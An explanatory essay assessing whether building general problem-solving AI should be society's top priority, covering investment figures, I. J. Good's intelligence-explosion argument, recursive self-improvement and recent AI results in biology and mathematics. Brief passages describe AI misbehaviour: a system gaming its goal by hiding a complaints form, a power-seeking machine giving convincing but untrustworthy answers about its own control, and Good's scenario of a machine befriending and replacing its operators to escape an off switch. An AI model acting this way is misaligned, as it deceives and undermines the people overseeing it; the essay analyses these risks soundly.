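# Should building general problem-solving AI be society's top priority?

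## What the claim says and what it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do mental work, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Most such systems do one job. Since the 1960s some people have argued for a machine that could understand almost any hard problem and work out what to do about it. Some of them hold that society should make this machine its central goal. Cancer, poverty and clean energy each have their own researchers and budgets. They reason that society should build the machine first because it could do research that would help with all of these problems.

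The priority claim is that building general problem-solving AI should be society's central goal and receive very large resources. People who try to defend it often defend a much milder claim instead, such as that the machine would be useful, that humanity should build it some day, or that private firms should be allowed to build it. Someone can think the machine would be useful without wanting anyone to fund it now, or think humanity should build it but prefer to wait forty years. Someone can also think private firms should be allowed to build it without thinking that the rest of society owes them anything. The priority claim doesn't even imply that private firms should be allowed to build the machine, since someone who accepts it might want only governments to do so.

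The claim depends most on whether this AI should be built now rather than some day. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) distinguish the aim that life from Earth eventually reaches its full potential from the aim that progress comes soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. Someone who cares only about the eventual outcome has little reason to hurry, unless delay is dangerous.

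### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable humans. For example, a single system might do accounts, draft a lease and plan a laboratory experiment, all to a professional standard. Some definitions also include physical work, and some require expert skill, so a claim that AGI has arrived, or is thirty years off, means little unless the speaker defines the term.

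Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess app on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in medicine, law and engineering. Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and they list health, transport, energy and education among the fields that would benefit. Much of the priority claim's appeal comes from this prospect. However, the term has become ambiguous. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the new name can refer to systems as limited as a spam filter.

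Specialised AI does one task or works in one field. A car's navigation system, for example, only finds routes. Agentic AI pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. An ordinary chatbot looks up train times, while an agentic system buys the ticket and rebooks if there is a strike. A system can be specialised without being agentic, agentic without being specialised, or both, like a robot vacuum cleaner, which is specialised and modestly agentic. The priority claim doesn't require a system that acts on its own solutions, so it also covers a general system that only gives advice.

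Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If a shop tells its system to reduce customer complaints and the system hides the complaints form, the shop has an alignment problem. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An asteroid big enough to kill everybody is an existential risk, but an earthquake that flattens a city is not, because the world recovers from it.

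### Five conditions

Building general problem-solving AI should be society's top priority only if all five of these conditions hold: the machine would be highly valuable, it is feasible to build, a general system has an advantage over specialised ones, the risk is acceptable, and the project is better than other uses of the same resources.

A valley has 100 million crowns to spend. Its wells are dirty, its orchards have a blight and its river floods. An engineer proposes to put the whole fund into one thinking machine that would work out answers to all of this. She gives the machine a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, its answers will be worth 700 million to the valley, but cheap specialised tools (a water tester, a blight scanner) would bring 100 million of that anyway, so she credits the machine with 600 million. The machine would also run the dam, and she sees a 1 percent chance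 that it drowns the valley, a loss she puts at 5,000 million. The best other use of the fund, new pipes and a flood wall, would bring 200 million. Her sum is:

0.5 × (700 − 100) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 250 million

That beats 200 million, so the machine comes first. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | Expected benefit of the machine (millions) | Best other use (millions) | Does the machine come first? |
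|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 200 | Yes |
| Value: its answers are worth 500, not 700 | 150 | 200 | No |
| Feasibility: a 30 percent chance of working, not 50 | 130 | 200 | No |
| Generality: specialised tools bring 400, not 100 | 100 | 200 | No |
| Risk: a 5 percent chance of drowning the valley, not 1 | 50 | 200 | No |
| Other uses: pipes and wall bring 300, not 200 | 250 | 300 | No |

Each change could happen for ordinary reasons. The value falls if people in the valley already know how to clean their wells and lack only the crews and the permission to dig. Feasibility depends on whether the money would bring the machine closer, as well as on the engineering. The problems current systems have already solved are relevant to this condition. In three of the five cases where the claim fails, the machine still returns more than the 100 million it costs, so it would be worth buying but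 should not come first.

The sum simplifies the real question in at least two ways. It treats a drowned valley as a large loss that gains could outweigh, whereas many people would set a limit on the chance of a flood and refuse to exceed it for any gain. It also assumes the valley is safe to begin with. Faster, Please!'s *AI’s superintelligence gamble*, a newsletter post from a pro-growth writer, frames the real debate as whether standing still is riskier. That is a fair point in principle, because if the dam is already cracked, the sum should also include the danger of not building. But this supports the engineer's case only to the extent that her machine would find and mend the crack.

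The conditions also interact, because a more capable machine would probably be both more valuable and more dangerous. An argument that raises the estimate of value can therefore raise the estimate of risk.

### A ranking, and whose money

Calling something a top priority ranks it above other things, so the claim depends on how it compares with them. The White House website has a menu of nine "Top Priorities", with "Lead the World in AI" first, above the economy and national security. Such a list is easy to write, but the ranking is tested when two items need the same engineers, electricity or tax money and one has to go without. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

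How building general problem-solving AI compares with other priorities depends on who is spending and how much others have already spent. A donor with a million dollars has to ask what that million would add. A fire service may be a town's most important expense, but a ninth fire engine may still be a waste.

People easily confuse "worth its cost" with "best use of the money", as an argument about AI safety spending shows. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on a life, about $10 million. On that figure, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The Effective Altruism Forum page *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) includes a reply that charities recommended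 by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less. The reply is right that passing a cost-benefit test does not make something the best use of a dollar, but its ratio is misleading because it compares the most that society would pay to save a life ($10 million) with an actual price ($5,000). A proper comparison would need the price of saving a life through AI safety work, which nobody knows with any confidence.

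Governments have to consider questions that private donors can ignore, because taxpayers cannot opt out and ministers must answer for what they leave unfunded, such as a hospital. Public money also tends to achieve most where private money will not go. If firms are already racing to build general AI, extra government funding may change little, and a government may achieve more by funding work that the firms neglect.

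An investor asks whether the investment will make money, which leaves out most of what the priority claim is about. People who never buy the product may still benefit from it, and in a catastrophe most of the losses would fall on people who own no shares.

### The money already committed

The largest sums come from the private sector. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's planned capital spending for the year (data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment) was put at about $725 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The figure was $745 billion at the end of July (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*) and $720–740 billion at the end of October, with more than $515 billion of it spent in nine months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

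| Firm | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the 2026 calls to slow AI development change the firms' plans.

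Capital spending by four firms is an imperfect measure of AI investment because it leaves out private companies and most of Asia, and includes spending unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this by adding the missing companies and subtracting what the big American firms spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth in their spending since then has gone to AI. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9 percent of world output, including $581 billion in the United States. The bank concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, though two other methods gave similar totals. It expects US AI investment to reach 2.8 percent of US output in 2028, within the 2 to 5 percent range where earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies peaked.

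Much of this money serves commercial products. According to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, Amazon rents computing power to other companies, Google puts AI into search and advertising, Microsoft puts it into its office software, and Meta uses it to rank posts and target advertisements. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each firm mentions superintelligence, recorded no mentions by Amazon or Google.

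Investors treat the build-out as a bet that could go wrong. From January to September, the firms and Oracle together had $556.9 billion in capital spending, more than the $542.9 billion in cash from their operations, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Only 16 percent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. A society that had adopted the priority claim would be unlikely to let its central project depend on fund managers' sentiment.

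Commerce and the pursuit of more general systems overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of that went on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. So private investors are funding more capable AI heavily because they expect a return, and no public decision put that goal ahead of others.

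Public spending is far smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.5 billion of US federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. The four firms spent ten times the twelve-year total in the third quarter of 2026 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the European figure omits research grants and often records a contract's maximum value instead of the amount paid. The US money was spread across several agencies, not devoted to one large project. In 2024 the health department and the National Science Foundation awarded most of the grants, and the Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of the contracts and similar agreements. These figures predate the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science.

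Spending on AI safety bears directly on the condition of acceptable risk. Bostrom and colleagues propose judging any path to superintelligence partly by how much good-quality safety effort goes with it. Nobody has a reliable total for this spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running donor digest, lists eleven funders whose figures add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half in both years. The entries are often best guesses, count some money twice, and exclude the AI companies' own safety work. The only source for that work is a weak one, EA Crux Project's wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale*. It estimates $400–700 million inside the leading labs in 2025 and $0.7–1.25 billion across all sectors. Its figure for philanthropy, at most $250 million, is well below what the *Bulletin*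 gives for Coefficient Giving alone. Substituting the *Bulletin*'s total for that figure gives roughly $1.1–1.6 billion for 2025, but this is itself a guess because both sources rely on guesses.

The order of magnitude is more certain. Even the $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 is less than 0.2% of Goldman Sachs's trillion-dollar figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes safety spending as close to zero percent of world output and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budgets. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guesses that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

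Some larger figures are assumptions, pledges or proposals. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. He assumed that share as a starting point rather than measuring it. He also notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence. He adds that a group of researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

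Jones would spend much more. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its output on reducing AI risk, more than $310 billion a year. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending was slightly over 8 percent of output. In about a third of the runs, the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or because the money would not have reduced it.

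## I. J. Good's argument of 1965

Irving John Good was a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with an unusually strong case for priority: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If that is true, and if more money would bring the machine sooner, then building it should be society's top priority, because society's other goals depend on people surviving.

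### From one machine to an explosion

The argument that made the paper famous comes after the opening, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
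5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first round of improvement follows almost directly from Good's definition. People built the machine, and the machine is far better than people at building machines, so it should be able to build something better than itself. The next round doesn't follow in the same way, because the definition compares the machine only with people and doesn't specify how much harder the third machine is to design than the second.

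Even the first step of Good's argument has a gap. Good compares the machine with any one person, but a large organisation with many specialists and laboratories would probably have built it. The machine could outperform each specialist and still achieve less than all of them together, unless its owners could afford many copies.

Good's "last invention" claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A machine that is better than people at everything intellectual is also better at inventing, so people can leave inventing to it even if progress continues at the old pace. The explosion affects how fast the benefits arrive and how far the machine surpasses its makers.

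### Cost, value and date

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good's reply appears in James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

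The factor of two is a guess that seems to come from reasoning in an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

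He based his cost estimate in that chapter on the number of parts in the brain, with some 10 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex and perhaps a hundred branches on each. He added that he might have overestimated, because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. His estimate covers the hardware but not the research needed to discover how to connect the parts, which could have cost far more.

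Good expected medicine and information retrieval to make "giant strides every month" and called the machine "cheap at the price". He also expected it to eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and to design cheap robots, which would cause unemployment. He thought the machine would have to give useful political and economic advice just to make up for the trouble it caused.

Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978. His 1965 paper was more cautious. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He had allowed for this in 1962, when he wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against one. In that case, machines would only be "fantastically useful" for looking things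 up, translating and writing uninspired poetry.

Good's error about the date counts against making the machine society's top priority in 1965, though it doesn't refute his argument. He wrote that designers first needed to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both. He correctly expected artificial neural networks to be central to the design, but a government that had trusted him and spent heavily would probably have waited decades for a return.

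### Asking the machine how to control it

Barrat points out that people who quote the "last invention" line usually cut the words about docility. The full sentence is odd. People need to control the machine because they can't be sure it will do what they want, yet they are supposed to learn how by asking it. The answer is useful only if they can trust it, and in that case they seem to have the control already.

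Good says what follows *if* the machine is docile and doesn't claim that it will be, so his sentence isn't logically circular. It becomes circular when someone treats it as a safety plan.

One version of the argument avoids this circularity. Suppose an early machine is only modestly better than its makers, and they have good reasons to trust it that didn't come from the machine itself. It could help them work out how to control its successor, and they could check its proposals, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. That would be a real gain, but it depends on having those independent reasons and on people still being able to check the work. A fast intelligence explosion would leave little time for checking. If capable machines also tend to seek power, as some researchers argue, an untrustworthy machine would give convincing answers too.

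Good's other writings suggest that he saw most of this. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI danger, quotes him saying in 1959 that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to discuss safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Yet in 1982 he returned to the same circular idea, suggesting that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that make an ethical machine hard to build.

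So the condition of acceptable risk takes up one clause of the 1965 argument, and Good put no probability on the machine being docile.

### Why would survival depend on it?

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* offers very little support for its opening sentence. Good goes straight from human survival to the need to understand the brain. According to the contents list, the section on the machine's value takes up about four of the roughly fifty pages. Most of the rest deals with meaning, memory and assemblies of neurons. The closest Good comes to giving a reason is to suggest, in a passage that Barrat quotes, that the machines might solve the social problems they create as well as those "created by microbes and men".

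Barrat fills the gap with the problems of the day, such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. The timing fits, since Good traces the paper to talks that began in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. But Barrat's explanation is a biographer's account of what worried Good, and it doesn't show that Good was right.

To support his claim, Good would have had to name a threat likely to kill everyone, explain how the machine would remove it, and show that nothing easier would do so in time. It's hard to see how a clever machine would have ended the arms race, for instance, when both sides already knew they would be safer with fewer missiles. He would also have had to show that the machine was less dangerous than the threat.

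The roboticist Hans Moravec later gave the kind of argument that Good left out. lukeprog quotes him writing in 1988 that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture could deal with it better. This is a decent reason to build intelligent machines some day, but asteroids are a poor reason to hurry. Those large enough to kill everyone are so rare that a few decades of extra care would add almost nothing to the danger. Engineered viruses are a better reason to hurry, if the machine would help defenders more than attackers.

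People have survived for six decades without the machine. This is weaker evidence against Good than it looks, because if he had been right and people had died out, no one would be alive to observe it.

### "Extinction" for "survival"

Good later changed his mind, according to Barrat. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. After quoting the 1965 opening, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He argued that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings".

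The evidence for this is thin but fairly direct. Barrat quotes Good's words from a document that Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him. But nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. Barrat also has a reason to favor the story, since his book argues that an intelligence explosion would end badly. His account is believable because it doesn't require Good to have changed his mind much. Good had considered extermination possible since 1959, and in 1998 he still expected the machines to be powerful. He had become more pessimistic about whether rival countries would let anyone keep control of them.

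People who cite Good's authority for the opening sentence are citing a view that he seems to have abandoned. A change of mind isn't an argument against that view, though, and one remark about lemmings shouldn't count for much.

### Could the explosion fizzle out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that the rapid growth Good thought unquestionable would follow. In a 2014 model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. At a more familiar fast rate, doubling every two years, intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

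Accelerating growth also tends to stop. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, but growth later slowed.

Thorstad expects a slowdown in AI mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and nobody puts them back. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but their research productivity fell 18-fold, so they needed more people and money to keep up that pace.

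The chip figures damage Good's argument less than they seem to. Capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times over those years, so an 18-fold rise in effort is only about 14 percent more effort per doubling. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, without any extra people, progress would have sped up if each doubling made them more than 14 percent more productive as researchers, and slowed down if it made them less than 14 percent more productive. Judging Good's argument therefore requires knowing how much better at research each improvement makes the machine, as well as how much harder ideas get to find.

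Thorstad answers this too, according to an online *Summary* of his paper, by arguing that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence over the past fifty years. That is plausible, but "diminishing" could mean gains of 20 percent per doubling or 5 percent, and whether an explosion happens depends on which.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a general test. They ask by what percentage the pace of improvement changes when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, with the number of human researchers and computing power held fixed. This percentage is called an elasticity. If it is above 1, progress accelerates on its own, while if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

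A hypothetical system starts at level 100 and improves by 40 points a year, a growth rate of 40 percent. The table shows how fast it is improving when it reaches level 400.

| Elasticity | Points gained per year at level 400 | Growth rate at level 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 160 | 40 percent |
| 1.5 | 320 | 80 percent |

In the top row, the better system finds twice as many improvements as the old one, so the feedback is real. But because the system is four times as good, its growth rate has halved.

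The total elasticity has two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, which is where the emptying pond comes in. The other is Good's loop: better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its two links:

total = direct effect + (algorithms → capability × capability → new algorithms)

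With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows. If the last link strengthens from 0.8 to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Good was right that the loop exists, but he assumed without argument that it would be strong enough to make progress accelerate.

Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the acceleration in AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and calculate that each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. This threshold is unrelated to the 14 percent figure for chips, which was per doubling. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding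 agents. Over ten points, that compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, while the threshold would require about 4 times.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that the loop is getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues largely agree. They say there is ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. Thorstad disputes growth sustained over many orders of magnitude, but a burst of acceleration that ended after a few doublings could still change a great deal.

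Several things could hold the loop back, though. AI may help with only some parts of research, leaving human judgement as the scarce input. Labs also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it would limit even brilliant researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI doing more of the research doesn't by itself show that the process sustains itself. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", described the economics of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

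For now, then, AI progress depends on continued spending. The hundreds of billions that the big technology firms are spending on data centres can make AI improve faster even with an elasticity below 1, but the improvement slows when the spending stops growing. In Good's argument, people had to pay only for the first machine, which would take care of everything afterwards. If the feedback loop is weak, making AI the top priority means raising its budget every year, which is harder to justify over other uses of the money.

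Even a strong feedback loop might not produce what Good promised. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better AI algorithms, from broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. AI could get rapidly better at improving AI while making much slower progress on medicine or clean energy. Good ruled this out by defining his machine as better than people at everything, but real machines could start to improve themselves long before they can run a clinical trial well.

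## DeepMind's plan and what general systems have solved

Good wrote about his machine but never tried to build it. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded the London company DeepMind to attempt something close to it. He pitched investors a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The founders were serious, but Hassabis recalled in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published that people were "quite confused".

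Hassabis used "solving intelligence" to mean building AGI, which *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He had science and medicine in mind when he said "everything else", particularly large questions such as what time is. He now expects AI to help with climate and energy too, but the original plan was not a promise to end poverty or war.

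DeepMind began with video games, which keep score automatically and are easy to replay. For months its first system couldn't win a single point at Pong, and the company was running through its couple of million dollars. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Hassabis started work on proteins as soon as he got back from the match.

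### Root nodes

Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving a few "root node" problems opens whole branches of research. Protein folding was one, and he also lists fusion energy, weather, materials design and basic mathematics. On this view, solving general intelligence would open the way to all the other root nodes, which is more or less the argument for making it the top priority. But opening a branch only starts the work on it, so the value of solving a root node depends on how much work remains and who can do it.

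A problem must also suit the available techniques, which Hassabis judges by three tests. First, there should be too many possible answers to check one by one. Second, there should be enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a system to learn which answers are plausible. Third, there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game. Go passes easily because it has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, AlphaGo could play itself as many times as needed, and the rules define a win.

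### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape of a single protein used to take years and very expensive equipment, so biologists had wanted for fifty years to predict the shape from the order. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many to try them all.

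DeepMind trained its system, AlphaFold, on about 150,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public databank. Training adjusted the system to shrink the gap between its predictions and the measured shapes. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, because if two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the chain folds. Since 150,000 examples is a small number for this kind of learning, DeepMind also trained the system on its own most confident predictions for proteins that nobody had measured.

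DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that structural biologists have run every two years since 1994. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind reported a median of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. The first version of AlphaFold had won that group in 2018 with less than 60.

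DeepMind then predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Each prediction includes a confidence rating for each part of the protein. Hassabis says about three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold is a very good research tool for medicine. Scientists working on neglected tropical diseases can start from the shape of a protein instead of spending years finding it. But AlphaFold has not produced a list of cures. AlphaFold 2 predicts the static shape of one protein, and its successor adds how molecules interact in pairs, while a living cell depends on long chains of such interactions. A drug also has to reach its target without poisoning the patient, and then work in people. Isomorphic Labs, which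 Google's parent company set up to build on AlphaFold, aims to cut drug discovery from years to months, but Hassabis still described this as a hope in June 2026. He also said that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that his field should cure cancer instead of talking about it.

Both sides of the argument about priority can cite AlphaFold as evidence. A laboratory pursuing AGI built it, and Hassabis says the approach carried over from Go, where the system learned which options were plausible and then searched only among those. A funder who insisted on immediate medical uses in 2010 would probably not have funded research on playing Pong.

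However, AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures. It needed ideas from DeepMind's general AI research but not a general system, so people who want to build only specialised systems also cite it. Hassabis partly agrees with them. If it had been up to him, he would have built AGI slowly in a shared research institute like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but society would have had more systems like AlphaFold in the meantime.

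Nobody can know how long biologists would have taken without DeepMind. David Baker's group in Seattle published a system nearly as accurate within a year of the contest, but it had already seen DeepMind outline the method. AlphaFold is therefore decent evidence that research into general learning methods produces benefits on the way to AGI, but much weaker evidence for spending very large sums on the final stage.

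### The mathematics of 2026

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have the best record on open problems of any general systems. They also draft letters and write software. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. Experts complained to Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit.

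Most of the checking since then has relied on Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Once someone translates a proof into Lean, a computer can test every step. This test can't show whether the translation matches the proof on paper, whether the theorem is the one people care about, or who had the idea first. All three became issues within three months.

The **Navier–Stokes equations** describe how water and air flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the speed of a smooth flow could become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claims that it can. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals in towards a point while its total energy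 stays finite. OpenAI claimed to have solved the versions of the problem that allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. Those versions count for the prize, but they leave open whether the speed could also become infinite without an outside force.

Around 10,000 copies of the system worked in parallel and reached the solution in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. In October a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The claim is therefore probably right, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

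The European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the problem "may" have been resolved, and that the strategy is close to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also worked on the problem for almost a year with AI tools from both companies, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies having accessed the pair's data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. If people with ordinary AI tools were weeks from a similar result, the stronger system saved weeks, which is worth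 something but much less than saving 90 years.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of results from the same unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published papers on fewer than one in ten. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

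One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the function lie on a single line, at 1/2, inside a strip from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a margin at the edge of the strip that keeps getting thinner higher up. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros beyond 7/8 at any height. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, said that a human would have won a Fields Medal for this result on the spot.

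By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawn papers came from a group of papers without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the unverified part. Some papers are barely readable. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague who would have rejected one as a journal editor.

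OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. Nobody outside the company has been able to try the system on anything else, which makes it hard to judge how general it is.

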